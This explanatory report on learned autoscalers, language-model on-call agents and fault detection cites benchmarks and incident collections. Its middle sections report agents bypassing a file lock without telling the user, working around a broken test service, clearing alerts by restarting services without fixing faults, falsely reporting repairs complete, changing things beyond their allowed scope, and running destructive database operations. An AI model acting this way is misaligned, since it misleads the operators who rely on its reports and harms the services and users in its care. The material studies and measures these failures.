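### What a weighted cost leaves out

The Rossi results are in units of a single cost, which adds up three kinds of harm:

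cost = 0.90 × service-level violations + 0.09 × resources used + 0.01 × reconfigurations

In undisturbed conditions, the Rossi autoscaler made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations in each stretch of workload, and the threshold rule made 56. If each reconfiguration counts as 1 before weighting, the difference adds only about 14 units to the cost. An operator might give reconfigurations much more weight. At Slack, for instance, a burst of new servers overwhelmed the service that had to set them up.

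When Khilji and colleagues recalculated the cost with a weight of 0.30 for reconfigurations, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 units to 487. The threshold rule had the lowest cost at every weight they tried, but the size of its lead depended largely on the weight. They recommend reporting violations, reconfigurations, overload and the slowest response times separately, so readers can apply their own priorities.

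They also object to giving the SLO a weight at all. In their view, an SLO is a condition the system has to meet, so trading it off against other terms is a category error even if every measurement is accurate. In the online shop example, meeting the target adds 1 point to the reward and each server subtracts 0.02. If a very busy day requires 60 servers, meeting the target scores 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, while running one server and failing nearly every customer scores −0.02. Training on this reward therefore favours abandoning the target on the days when demand is highest. A larger reward for meeting the SLO would only raise the number of servers above which missing it scores better, whereas a constraint would rule out missing the target whenever it can be met.

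The argument is weaker during a fault. If the database has stalled, the shop may miss its target whether it runs 10 servers or 100. When every action misses the target, the target can't be used to choose between them, so the designer still has to specify which failures are worse.

### Learned autoscalers on unfamiliar traffic

In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present RLScale-Bench, a simulated benchmark that compares six reinforcement learning algorithms with the proportional rule at a target load of 70%. They trained each algorithm on randomly drifting traffic, then ran the trained policies on that traffic and on five other patterns, including steady growth, random bursts and a single sudden spike. The comparison also included a controller that acts at random. Each of the eight controllers ran five times on each pattern, for a total of 240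 runs.

Among controllers that usually met the SLO, the proportional rule was the cheapest on all six patterns. The DDPG algorithm cost between a third and about half as much, but only because it always ran a single server, and it missed the SLO constantly on most patterns. The reward penalised a missed SLO 100 times as heavily as a running server, so this wasn't reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's behaviour to its continuous outputs, which are poorly suited to choosing a whole number of servers, and perhaps also to short training.

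Learning helped most on bursty traffic. An agent trained with the PPO algorithm had 54% fewer violations than the rule (13.7 against 30.0) and cost 24% more. An agent trained with another algorithm, SAC, had only 8.1 violations and cost about 48% more than the rule. But on the sudden spike, the rule had the fewest violations, at 15.0 against 18.9 for the best learned agent. These totals are best read as relative scores, because the paper defines them as counts of 15-second steps, yet some approach 1,000 when an hour-long run has only 240 steps.

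Part of PPO's advantage may come from running more servers. The benchmark tried only one target for the rule, and a lower one, such as 55%, would also have left more room for bursts. Still, a business that loses a lot of money in every overload might reasonably accept PPO's extra cost.

Other results on shifted workloads are also mixed. *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling* (2026) describes learned schedulers that sometimes did worse than basic rules when the structure of the jobs differed from their training data. *RobustScaler* (2022) tested an autoscaler built on a learned model of when requests arrive, deleting five minutes of requests from every hour of the record and adding bursts elsewhere. A simple rule did better at low budgets when the bursts were small, but the learned model overtook it as the bursts grew.

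The readings in RLScale-Bench were accurate, so it can't show what bad telemetry does. Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025) looked at this more directly in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*. They studied two PPO-trained autoscalers on real and artificial workloads and found unstable policies and worse performance. They blame changes in the workload and the system, unreliable and delayed metrics, and interference from other control software, which makes it hard to tell what the agent's own action caused. They conclude that autoscaling is a partially observed decision problem, like the robot in the corridor. Their results are evidence that bad metrics can hurt a learned autoscaler, but they don't show whether a rule would cope better with the same metrics.

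Hand-written rules have trouble with late, missing or misleading measurements. Straesser, Grohmann and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is It Not Solved Yet?*, ran a business application under realistic traffic and scaled it with the proportional rule. Collecting measurements from a program took 0.2 to 10 seconds, and the long delays came mainly when the program was overloaded. Some overloaded programs reported no valid figures. When the gateway that passes on users' requests was overloaded, fewer requests reached the services behind it, their processor load fell, and the rule sometimes removed servers from them. Those services then struggled when the gateway recovered.

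This lag is harder to handle than the fixed 10 seconds at TU Wien. A controller might cope with a constant delay by learning to act early or less often. If the delay appears only during an overload, the controller has little chance to learn from it, and the delay comes when a prompt decision matters most.

### Tests in which something breaks

Late readings, noise, heavy tails and new traffic patterns all differ from a service that has stopped responding. A controller can get a reading that is 10 seconds late by waiting, but waiting doesn't help when the service has stalled, and even an accurate, current reading can then mislead. Khilji and colleagues list component failures among the things current benchmarks omit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not capture machine failures.

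In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) ran a web application on rented servers, blocked access to their disks, and calculated what the hand-written Kubernetes rules would have done with the resulting measurements. In a separate test, he added 200 milliseconds of delay to incoming network traffic.

The two faults made the rules err in opposite directions. The network delay left threads waiting, which looked like low demand, so the rules underestimated the resources needed. The blocked disks drove processor load towards 100%, and on one type of server the rule overestimated the number of copies needed by 66.7%. A stalled component can therefore make a system look busy, rather than idle as the database did in the example with 100 servers. Park didn't test a learned controller, and the calculated decisions had no effect on the servers, so the experiment doesn't show whether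 those decisions would have made the faults worse.

Some tests of learned controllers include broken machines. *REACH* (2025) describes a learned system that moves running programs between machines. When the researchers disabled two of the six machines in a live test cluster, requests took 220 milliseconds on average, 19% less than with the default Kubernetes scheduler. But the agent acted only after the hand-written recovery process in Kubernetes had restarted the lost programs elsewhere, so it never had to recognise the failure. *TFR-GNN* (2026) reports that a learned scheduler beat a fixed rule by about 11% when machines failed. That scheduler receives each machine's reliability and the overall intensity of failures as inputs, which a controller facing an unexpected fault would lack.

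The test closest to the shop's problem involves a circuit breaker, which is software that immediately rejects requests to a failing service to give it time to recover. In *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, Barot and Borkhatariya (2026) had a learning program choose the settings for a circuit breaker and related safeguards once a minute, while the protected service was slow or returned errors.

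In one scenario from Barot and Borkhatariya's first results, 94.5% of users' requests were failing, but the controller's metrics showed an error rate of 0.10% and 99% of requests taking no more than about 138 milliseconds. The researchers had written the breaker's thresholds as fractions, but the software expected percentages, so a breaker meant to open at 50% failures opened at 0.5%. Their error rate also covered only requests that got past the breaker, while rejected requests added response times close to zero, so the settings that rejected the most traffic earned the highest reward. They discovered this by comparing the controller's figures with those of the program that generated the requests.

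With both mistakes fixed, the learner still did worse than the default settings in three of the four scenarios where meeting the SLO was possible, because it kept trying breakers that rejected most requests. After the researchers removed the strictest breakers from its options and limited retries of settings that had scored badly, it beat the default in all four. A simpler learner with the same restricted options did about as well, so the restrictions probably mattered more than the learning method.

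The choice of score matters here as well. The original reward could fall to about −20 in a single bad minute. Rescored with a reward that can't go below −2, the unrestricted learner's runs come out ahead of the default in all four scenarios. Users' experience gives yet another ranking:

| Scenario | Requests failed with default settings | Requests failed with restricted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate delay, 4% errors | 0.1% | 0.1% |
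| Longer delay, 10% errors | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| No delay, 30% errors | 32.5% | 9.4% |
| Delay switching on and off | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The learner had a large advantage when errors were very common. In two other scenarios it failed more users than the default did, but earned a higher reward because it answered faster. All the tests ran on one laptop with artificial faults, and the researchers designed their restrictions after seeing results from the same scenarios.

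The service in this experiment always replied, even if slowly or with an error. A service that accepts requests and never answers is a harder case, because an unfinished request adds nothing to the response times or the error count until it times out. None of these studies tested a learned controller on such a service.

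## Language-model agents that repair live systems

Companies have begun to give part of an on-call engineer's job to agents built on large language models. Such an agent reads alerts, logs and source code as text and acts by issuing commands. It can therefore attempt to repair faults that nobody listed in advance, whereas an autoscaler makes the same small decision every few seconds.

Language-model agents that repair live systems are learned control agents, but they were mostly trained elsewhere, on text and many kinds of task. The policy is usually frozen during a repair, so a fault doesn't retrain it. The agent remembers what it has read since the repair began, and it can look for more information before acting. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on broken services and found that they ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything. In principle,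 such an agent could notice that Slack's processors were idle while its threads were all in use, and then check the network.

An autoscaler receives an error as a number, if at all, whereas a language model can read "permission denied" and look for another way to do the same thing. A workaround is useful if the error is part of the fault but harmful if someone restricted access on purpose, and the message may be the same in both cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a model that found a file locked, bypassed the lock and never told the user. OpenAI reported in 2024 that one of its models worked around a broken test service to finish its task.

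### From a memory leak to a cleared alert

Suppose the online shop releases a new version of its checkout program with a memory leak, a bug that makes a program use more and more memory. Its memory use starts at 300 MB and grows by 10 MB a minute. An alert fires at 900 MB, because Kubernetes will kill the program at 1,000 MB. An agent's job is to respond to alerts.

| Time | Event | Memory | Alert |
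|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The new version starts | 300 MB | Off |
| 10:00 | Memory reaches the alert level | 900 MB | On |
| 10:05 | The agent restarts the program | 300 MB | Off |
| 10:08 | The agent makes a test purchase and reports a repair | 330 MB | Off |
| 11:05 | Memory reaches the alert level again | 900 MB | On |

Every reading at 10:08 is accurate. The alert is off, the program is running and customers can buy things, but the leak is still there. If the agent keeps restarting the program, it will do so about 22 times a day, and each restart may interrupt purchases. A restart can be a sensible stopgap while an engineer prepares a corrected version, but reporting it as a repair is a mistake because the engineer may then never look for the leak.

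A cleared alert is a proxy for a repaired service. It works for faults that a restart fixes, such as a one-off freeze with no lasting cause. Agents restart services often. In tests by Clark and colleagues, the command that two general coding agents used to restart services made up 29% to 40% of their changes to the system. A developer who used cleared alerts as a training reward would encourage more restarts, much as fast errors attracted the learning router.

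### How benchmarks decide that a repair worked

Testers of these agents must also choose a proxy for a repaired service. In AIOpsLab, an early benchmark that breaks live services for agents to fix, a repair passes if every service is up afterwards. ITBench, another early benchmark, counts an incident as repaired when its alert clears. The restart at 10:05 would meet both criteria. Clark and colleagues report that a program that only restarts pods in a loop can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

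Their own benchmark checks whether the fault itself is gone and whether the system is healthy, using both users' requests and the state of the servers. This would catch the leak, but the benchmark doesn't restart the system or wait a set time to see whether a repair lasts.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check. Its 20 tasks use three live applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. Each task has one to three faults, such as a database connection limit that is too low, and the agent has an hour to repair them under continuous traffic.

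A repair has to pass two checks. The first measures successful requests, response times and errors for three minutes after the agent finishes, and compares them with the healthy system. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also confirms that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. Before using a task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a known repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

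The paper reports 3,000 trials of ten models at several reasoning settings. Its abstract gives the best configuration's pass rate as 64.3%, but one of its charts gives 60.0%. Agents passed both checks in 38% of all trials.

If the benchmark had used only the first check, whether the service recovered under traffic, the agents would have passed 71% of trials, nearly double their actual score. In 990 trials, the service recovered but the repair failed the second check. Some of these agents may have fixed the fault properly but broken a rule about scope.

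### Stopping too early and changing too much

Fu and colleagues sorted the failures by what went wrong. A trial can appear in more than one row below.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The change was in place when the agent finished, but did not last | 782 |
| The agent reported that it had finished while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
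| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent never reported that it had finished | 317 |

The paper counts 1,948 failures in this analysis, while its pass rates imply 1,861, so the numbers are approximate.

Agents often found a correct action quickly but still failed to repair the service. Half the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the known repair, but only 59% of those trials passed. Of the rest, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records that the agent needed to clean up. An alert on the error rate can clear as soon as new requests succeed, even if thousands of old ones are still waiting.

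Another 329 trials with the full repair failed the second check, usually because of something else the agent did. In 145 of these, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it set a connection limit correctly but then raised it too far.

Tasks with several faults show a similar problem. In 595 trials, agents carried out only part of the known repair. They reported 549 of those trials as complete, but only 15 passed. Fixing one of two faults usually improves the readings, which an agent could easily take as a sign that it has found the cause.

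More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, but the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. The average cost of a trial more than doubled. Thinking for longer about a misleading reading gives an agent no new evidence unless it uses the time to collect better readings.

In a separate test, Fu and colleagues made a repair impossible by having an outside process restore a database fault about once a second. They ran one agent 17 times, and in 11 of those runs it reported the fault as resolved. The reports were false, but the agent had some evidence for them, because in each of the 11 runs it had successfully written to the database just before the fault returned. *Agents of Chaos*, which covers a two-week trial of agents with access to real computer systems, also describes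 several agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not.

### How often the shortcuts are deliberate

A false report of success can be an honest mistake or a deliberate shortcut. Fu and colleagues had four language models read the records of the trials and score each from 0 to 1 for suspicious behaviour. They defined three tiers:

- An attempt scores at least 0.3. This tier is broad and includes looking for solution files and other questionable actions, most of which had no effect on the result.
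- An exploit scores at least 0.85. Here the agent typically aims to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, for example by knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting one.
- A successful exploit is one that also passed the task.

All four judges scored 2,272 of the trials:

| Judge | Attempt or worse | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
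| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges disagree too much for the first column to be a useful estimate. They agree more closely that exploits were rare. Successful exploits are a subset of exploits, so they made up at most 3.2% of these trials, even by the strictest judge's count.

This is far below the number of repairs that did not last, which suggests that most symptom-hiding repairs in these tests were mistakes. But intent is hard to judge from a record, because an agent that restarts a leaking program may leave the same record whether or not it has noticed the leak. For the shop's owner, the difference between a mistake and deliberate hiding matters mainly when choosing a remedy. Better checks would help with both, but an agent that is trying to pass the checks may find a way to pass the new ones too.

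### A correct diagnosis and the wrong repair

An agent can also identify the fault and still choose the wrong action. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* with a benchmark called R2Act. They created 302 incidents in a demonstration shop, covering eight types of fault. Language models received the logs, measurements and system state, and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair. A repair counted as valid if it matched one on a list prepared for that incident.

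The five models that could also retrieve reference material did best. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time.

All five models nearly always chose valid repairs for overloaded processors, crashed programs and slow networks, which can be fixed by adding copies or restarting. The hardest faults were in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address. Restarting a service that can't find its neighbour doesn't fix the translation. No model produced a valid repair for any of the 96 DNS incidents, although they named the right service in at least 88% of them.

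Every model scored zero, which suggests that the marking was also strict. About 30% of all invalid repairs had a plausible action but an incomplete or badly formed plan, and the plans for DNS faults often omitted the name of the dependency to repair. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed hand-written rule that received the true diagnosis and picked a standard repair for each type of fault. Its repairs were invalid 40.1% of the time, about the same as those of the best models. So part of the gap comes from details that the diagnosis doesn't contain, such as which setting to change.

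One of the models, Qwen, proposed valid repairs for 146 incidents, or 71% of the 206 that remain when DNS incidents are excluded. Qi and colleagues carried out its plans on a live system, and all 146 restored the service. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the valid list, so the test does not measure how many "invalid" plans would also have worked.

Adding system events and measurements to the logs raised Qwen's share of valid repairs from 32% to 48% but made little difference to two of the other models. If a model has already identified the failed service, another reading that points to the same service may not help.

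Clark and colleagues found a smaller gap. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Their agents could act, look at the result and try again, while R2Act scored a single plan. The agents also succeeded 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, partly because they saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Retrying therefore seems valuable, as long as the reading the agent checks doesn't improve for the wrong reason.

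Dhatri C and Yashwanth report even better results in *Compositional Investigation*. Three models with reasoning switched on fixed all five incidents, and three without it fixed one each. The small effect of reasoning in Incident-Arena is consistent with this, because that study compared more reasoning with less, not reasoning with none. Five incidents are too few to show how agents would cope with harder ones.

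### Sixty faults in an hour

In most of these tests, an agent works on a single incident until it finishes. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of a running application for about 90 minutes while roughly 60 overlapping faults arrived. Some came from faulty code or settings that had passed the usual tests before release. Every two minutes, the benchmark gave the agent the full list of alerts and just under two minutes to respond. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it.

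An agent earned a third of a point for linking a fault's alerts to an incident, another third for then naming the right service and cause, and the last third for also repairing the fault before it ended. A repair counted only if the symptom did not return. In the paper's worked example, an agent restarts a service and the symptom disappears but then returns, so the agent gets no credit for a repair.

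The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used hand-written rules to group the alerts and a language model to produce one diagnosis and repair plan at each turn. A hand-written runbook that used no language model came second with 33.5. It had a fixed response to each alert, such as restarting a program that had run out of memory. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

The agents mostly acted on the right services. With one of the two language models, Kimi K2.5, every method that acted regularly took more than half of its actions on a service with an active fault. ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired. The hand-written runbook did no better, with only 4 of its 179 actions on a faulty service that it went on to repair.

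In one case, a release pointed a service to a bad version of its program, and the fix was to restore the previous version. The agent, Claude Code, identified the right service but first tried two settings changes, which had no effect, and a patch, which the system rejected. By the time it restored the previous version, only about two minutes of the fault remained, too little for the repair to take effect.

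Tian and colleagues also compared each method with a run in which nobody intervened. With Kimi, four methods seemed to cause more harm to users than no intervention, by 24% to 51%. But the method that came out 24% worse took only five actions in three runs, so much of the difference between methods may be chance.

The schedule was deliberately harsh, and the models were cheap, not the strongest available. ReAct repaired half of the faults in shorter runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full runs. The faults in the shorter runs also stayed until the end, so ReAct had more time for each. The near-zero repair rates show how these agents perform with a few minutes per fault and several faults at once, but they are much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform with an hour to repair one fault.

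Fu and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

### Reports from live use

Operators' reports are more favourable. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, lists several agents that companies already use in production. One assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%, though this does not show that it could repair faults unaided. Another had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. According to the survey, every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

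Reports from users are far more negative, but they are weak evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified the events they describe. The model labelled 43.4% of the complaints as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 6.0% as reward hacking and 2.4% as metric spoofing (a complaint can have several labels). It rated 3.4% as severe and 40.7% as causing no real damage.

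These percentages are shares of complaints, not of all agent use. People rarely post about repairs that went well. They also can't complain about faults they haven't noticed, which may partly explain the low share for metric spoofing. The collection shows that users run into many kinds of trouble with agents, but it can't be used to estimate how often an alert clears while the service is still broken.

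*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection curated by the evaluation group METR, has 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. It leaves out honest mistakes, which seem to be the more common problem in repair work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites one practitioner's account of a single incident, in which an agent at a company called PocketOS ran a destructive database operation without asking for confirmation. According to that account, the backups stored alongside the database were also lost.

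### On-call agents as control automation

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), the engineer behind Surfing Complexity, responds to a proposal by Boris Tane. Tane's company is built on the idea that agents should answer alerts first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein treats this as a form of control automation, because operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy.

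He appeals to Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which he takes to mean that a controller must become more complex as it handles more kinds of situation. Language models are complex enough to handle a great many, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. He expects it to become even harder to predict as models improve.

Hochstein thinks agents will often succeed. He worries that when an incident is too difficult for them, they will keep trying and make it worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineer would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, possibly while they were still making changes.

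This is a forecast, and he gives no example of it happening. Simpler controllers have caused similar trouble, as when Slack's autoscaler shut down the servers that engineers were investigating. But Slack's engineers could switch off one well-understood rule, while an agent may have made dozens of different changes.

The disagreement between Tane and Hochstein depends largely on whether an agent can recognise that it has failed. An agent that took the cleared alert at 10:05 as proof of a repair, for example, would have no reason to call anyone. Agents in Incident-Arena reported more than nine in ten of their partial repairs as complete, which gives some reason to doubt that agents can recognise failure. However, those agents could not call a person, and a test that let them do so would be more informative.

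## Detecting faults and proxy failure

An engineer monitoring a learned controller has to look for two problems. The first is a wrong reading, such as the 99.95% that the shop's timer kept repeating after it crashed. The second is a high score that no longer means customers get what they came for, even though every reading is correct. This happened when fast error pages counted towards the SLO. Sensor checks can catch the crashed timer but not the error pages, because the timer measured those correctly.

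### Late, impossible and unchanging readings

A fault is easiest to notice when it stops messages from arriving. A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running, and a monitor raises an alarm when a heartbeat does not arrive. Similarly, an age limit on data rejects any reading whose time stamp is too old. The US ocean-observing programme IOOS (2020) requires this test in its manual for checking sea temperature and salinity, and gives one hour as an example limit.

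Both checks can miss the crashed timer if another program forwards the stored figure every few seconds with a new time stamp, because the heartbeats still arrive and the data look fresh. The time stamp therefore has to record when the instrument took the measurement.

The manual also has tests for the values themselves, with example thresholds for temperature:

| Test | What it looks for | Example threshold |
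|---|---|---|
| Range | An implausible value | Below −2.5°C or above 40°C |
| Spike | A value far from the average of its two neighbours in time | 3°C is suspect, 8°C fails |
| Rate of change | A jump that is large for recent conditions | Three standard deviations of the last 25 hours |
| Flat line | A repeated value | Three equal readings are suspect, five fail |
| Low variation | A nearly flat series | Less than 0.1°C between highest and lowest in 12 hours |
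| Neighbour | A jump at one sensor but not at one nearby | Two standard deviations |

A stuck sensor repeats a single value. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, notes in its definition that this value can lie within the expected range. The reading then passes the range check, and because it never changes, it also passes the spike and rate checks. The flat-line test is meant to catch this fault, and it works well in the sea, where the temperature keeps changing. But controllers are often used to keep a quantity constant, so a flat line from a heated room may only mean that the heating works.

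Slow drift is harder to catch because each new reading is close to the last. An earlier edition of the manual, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, says automatic real-time checks most likely can't detect it.

A second sensor can help with both faults. IOOS recommends placing sensors of different types side by side and servicing them at different times, which makes it less likely that a single design flaw or servicing mistake affects both sensors. They have to be close together because readings can differ greatly across a few hundred metres of sea. When the two sensors disagree, the engineer knows that something is wrong but not which reading to use.

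### Residual tests

A residual test compares each reading with a prediction. The monitor predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and divides by the size of error it normally expects:

r = (reading − prediction) ÷ expected error

It raises an alarm when r is above a threshold, such as 3, or below minus that threshold.

Suppose a room is at 19°C and the heating is on. A model predicts that the room will warm by 0.4°C every ten minutes, with an expected error of 0.2°C. The sensor then sticks at 19.0°C. A range check that accepts readings from 5°C to 35°C will never flag this reading.

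If the monitor starts each prediction from the latest reading, it predicts 19.4°C, receives 19.0°C and gets r = −0.4 ÷ 0.2 = −2. Ten minutes later it starts from 19.0°C again and gets −2 again, so it never raises an alarm. It does better if it keeps predicting from the last reading before the fault. The expected error then grows with the square root of the number of steps, assuming the model's errors are independent, but the gap grows faster:

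| Minutes since the sensor stuck | Prediction | Reading | Expected error | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4°C | 19.0°C | 0.20°C | −2.0 |
| 20 | 19.8°C | 19.0°C | 0.28°C | −2.8 |
| 30 | 20.2°C | 19.0°C | 0.35°C | −3.5 |

The alarm comes after half an hour. If the heating had been holding the room steady at 19°C, the model would have predicted 19°C and the same flat readings would have raised no alarm. This avoids the false alarms that the flat-line test raises when a healthy sensor gives steady readings, but it also leaves a stuck sensor undetected until the room's temperature should have changed.

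A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but detects faults later. If a healthy sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or about every two and a half days at one reading every ten minutes.

Residual tests are common in engineering, but *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a paper on drone faults, cites stuck and drifting sensors as particularly difficult cases. If each prediction starts from the latest reading, it includes the earlier drift, so a sensor that drifts by 0.01°C per reading moves r by only 0.05. One remedy is to predict the reading from a different quantity. At a site near Bermuda, for example, water at 18°C should have a salinity of 36.5, and the test in the IOOS manual fails a reading that differs from this by more than 0.05. According to the manual, the test will probably be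 of little use in estuaries, where the relationship between temperature and salinity is less stable.

The controller can also hide a fault. Suppose a sensor reads 2°C too low and the target is 21°C. The controller heats the room until the sensor reads 21°C, so the readings look perfect while the room is at 23°C. The fault shows up instead as more heating than the weather explains. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), which concerns a device for making hydrogen, states the general result that with a faulty sensor, the measured error goes to zero but the true quantity misses its target. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites a study of heating and cooling systems in which the control loop masked or moved the signs of a fault. A monitor should therefore predict the controller's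 actions as well as the sensor's readings.

### Measures kept out of training

Someone has to measure the objective in another way to notice that a correct score has stopped reflecting it. The shop's owner could count completed sales from the payment company's records. This count only works as a check if it stays out of the reward and the policy's inputs. The owner also can't use it too often to choose between versions of the policy, because picking the best of fifty versions by their sales figures is a mild form of optimisation, and the winner's figure will be partly luck.

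Such measures are usually slow, which is often why the designer chose a proxy. If 3% of visitors normally buy something, the owner needs about 29,000 visitors to detect a drop to 2.7% at three standard errors, though a collapse in sales shows up much sooner.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests for other AI models. The agent kept revising its tests to make two particular models score lower, so it could have succeeded by exploiting quirks of those two. As a held-out measure, the researchers also ran a third model after every revision and never showed the agent its results. One set of tests, which the agent built with detailed human guidance, was hard for the third model too. It scored 39.1, and the other two scored 43.5 and 51.2. When the agent worked without guidance, on a test of its own choosing, the scores were 90, 84 and 80.

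A test can be hard because it is broken, and a third model would do badly on it too, so a held-out measure can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the proxy. One version of a test had the lowest score of its run so far, 47.4, and the loop rejected it only because a separate review found that its tasks were not feasible.

Another check compares the return the agent predicted with the return it received. Many learning methods already produce such predictions. When fifteen servers meet the shop's target, each interval earns 0.70, and with γ at 0.9 the agent should predict a return of 7.0. If the database stalls and the service misses its target in every interval, the actual return is −3.0. A gap that large shows that the system no longer behaves as it did in training, although 22 intervals must pass before the rewards received cover 90% of the return's total discount weight.

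This check doesn't find an exploit that the agent has learned well, because the predicted score matches the score received. The policy that runs two servers and returns quick errors predicts 0.96 per interval and receives 0.96. The comparison is more useful if the owner predicts sales instead. The owner can record how many sales the old controller made at each level of the score, then check whether the new one makes as many at the same level.

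### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The owner may have no outcome to measure until harm has occurred. Pan and colleagues proposed a test for detectors in this situation, Polynomaly, using the traffic and epidemic simulators from their study of flawed rewards. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not excellent, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

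The researchers collected 74 policies by training networks of different sizes. One researcher labelled each policy based on its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases, and 38 of the 74 were problematic. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks.

Their detectors let the unknown policy run. At regular steps they take the situation it has reached and compare how likely each policy is to choose each action there. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which in the form they use is

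½ × the sum, over all actions, of (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. Suppose the trusted policy would merge with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy has these the other way round. The distance is then 0.4, on a scale from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two. The detector then takes either the mean of the distances over the run or their range.

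Pan and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Simulator and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
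| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, average speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task. The two that use the mean performed close to chance on the proxy that taught cars to stop on the ramp. The detector that uses the range did much better on the epidemic task, possibly because the problematic policies behaved normally on most days and differed sharply on a few. An engineer would have to know in advance which detector suits the failure.

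The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). Many of the scores are 0.8 or higher, but they use the best threshold for each task, which someone can find only by already knowing which policies are problematic. In five of the fifteen combinations, the score is the same as a detector would get by flagging every policy. When 7 out of 10 policies are problematic, for example, flagging all 10 gives 0.824, which is what all three detectors scored.

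Detectors that measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one can also flag a policy that is much better. They are therefore probably most useful for choosing which policies a person should examine first.

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

About half of the policies in Polynomaly were problematic. Faults are much rarer in normal operation, so most alarms can be false even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose one step in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. In 100,000 steps, it would catch 95 of the 100 faulty steps and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, would be real.

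For an autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds, this means roughly 115 false alarms a day. Engineers who receive that many will presumably start to ignore them.

| Faulty steps caught | Healthy steps flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 48.7% |

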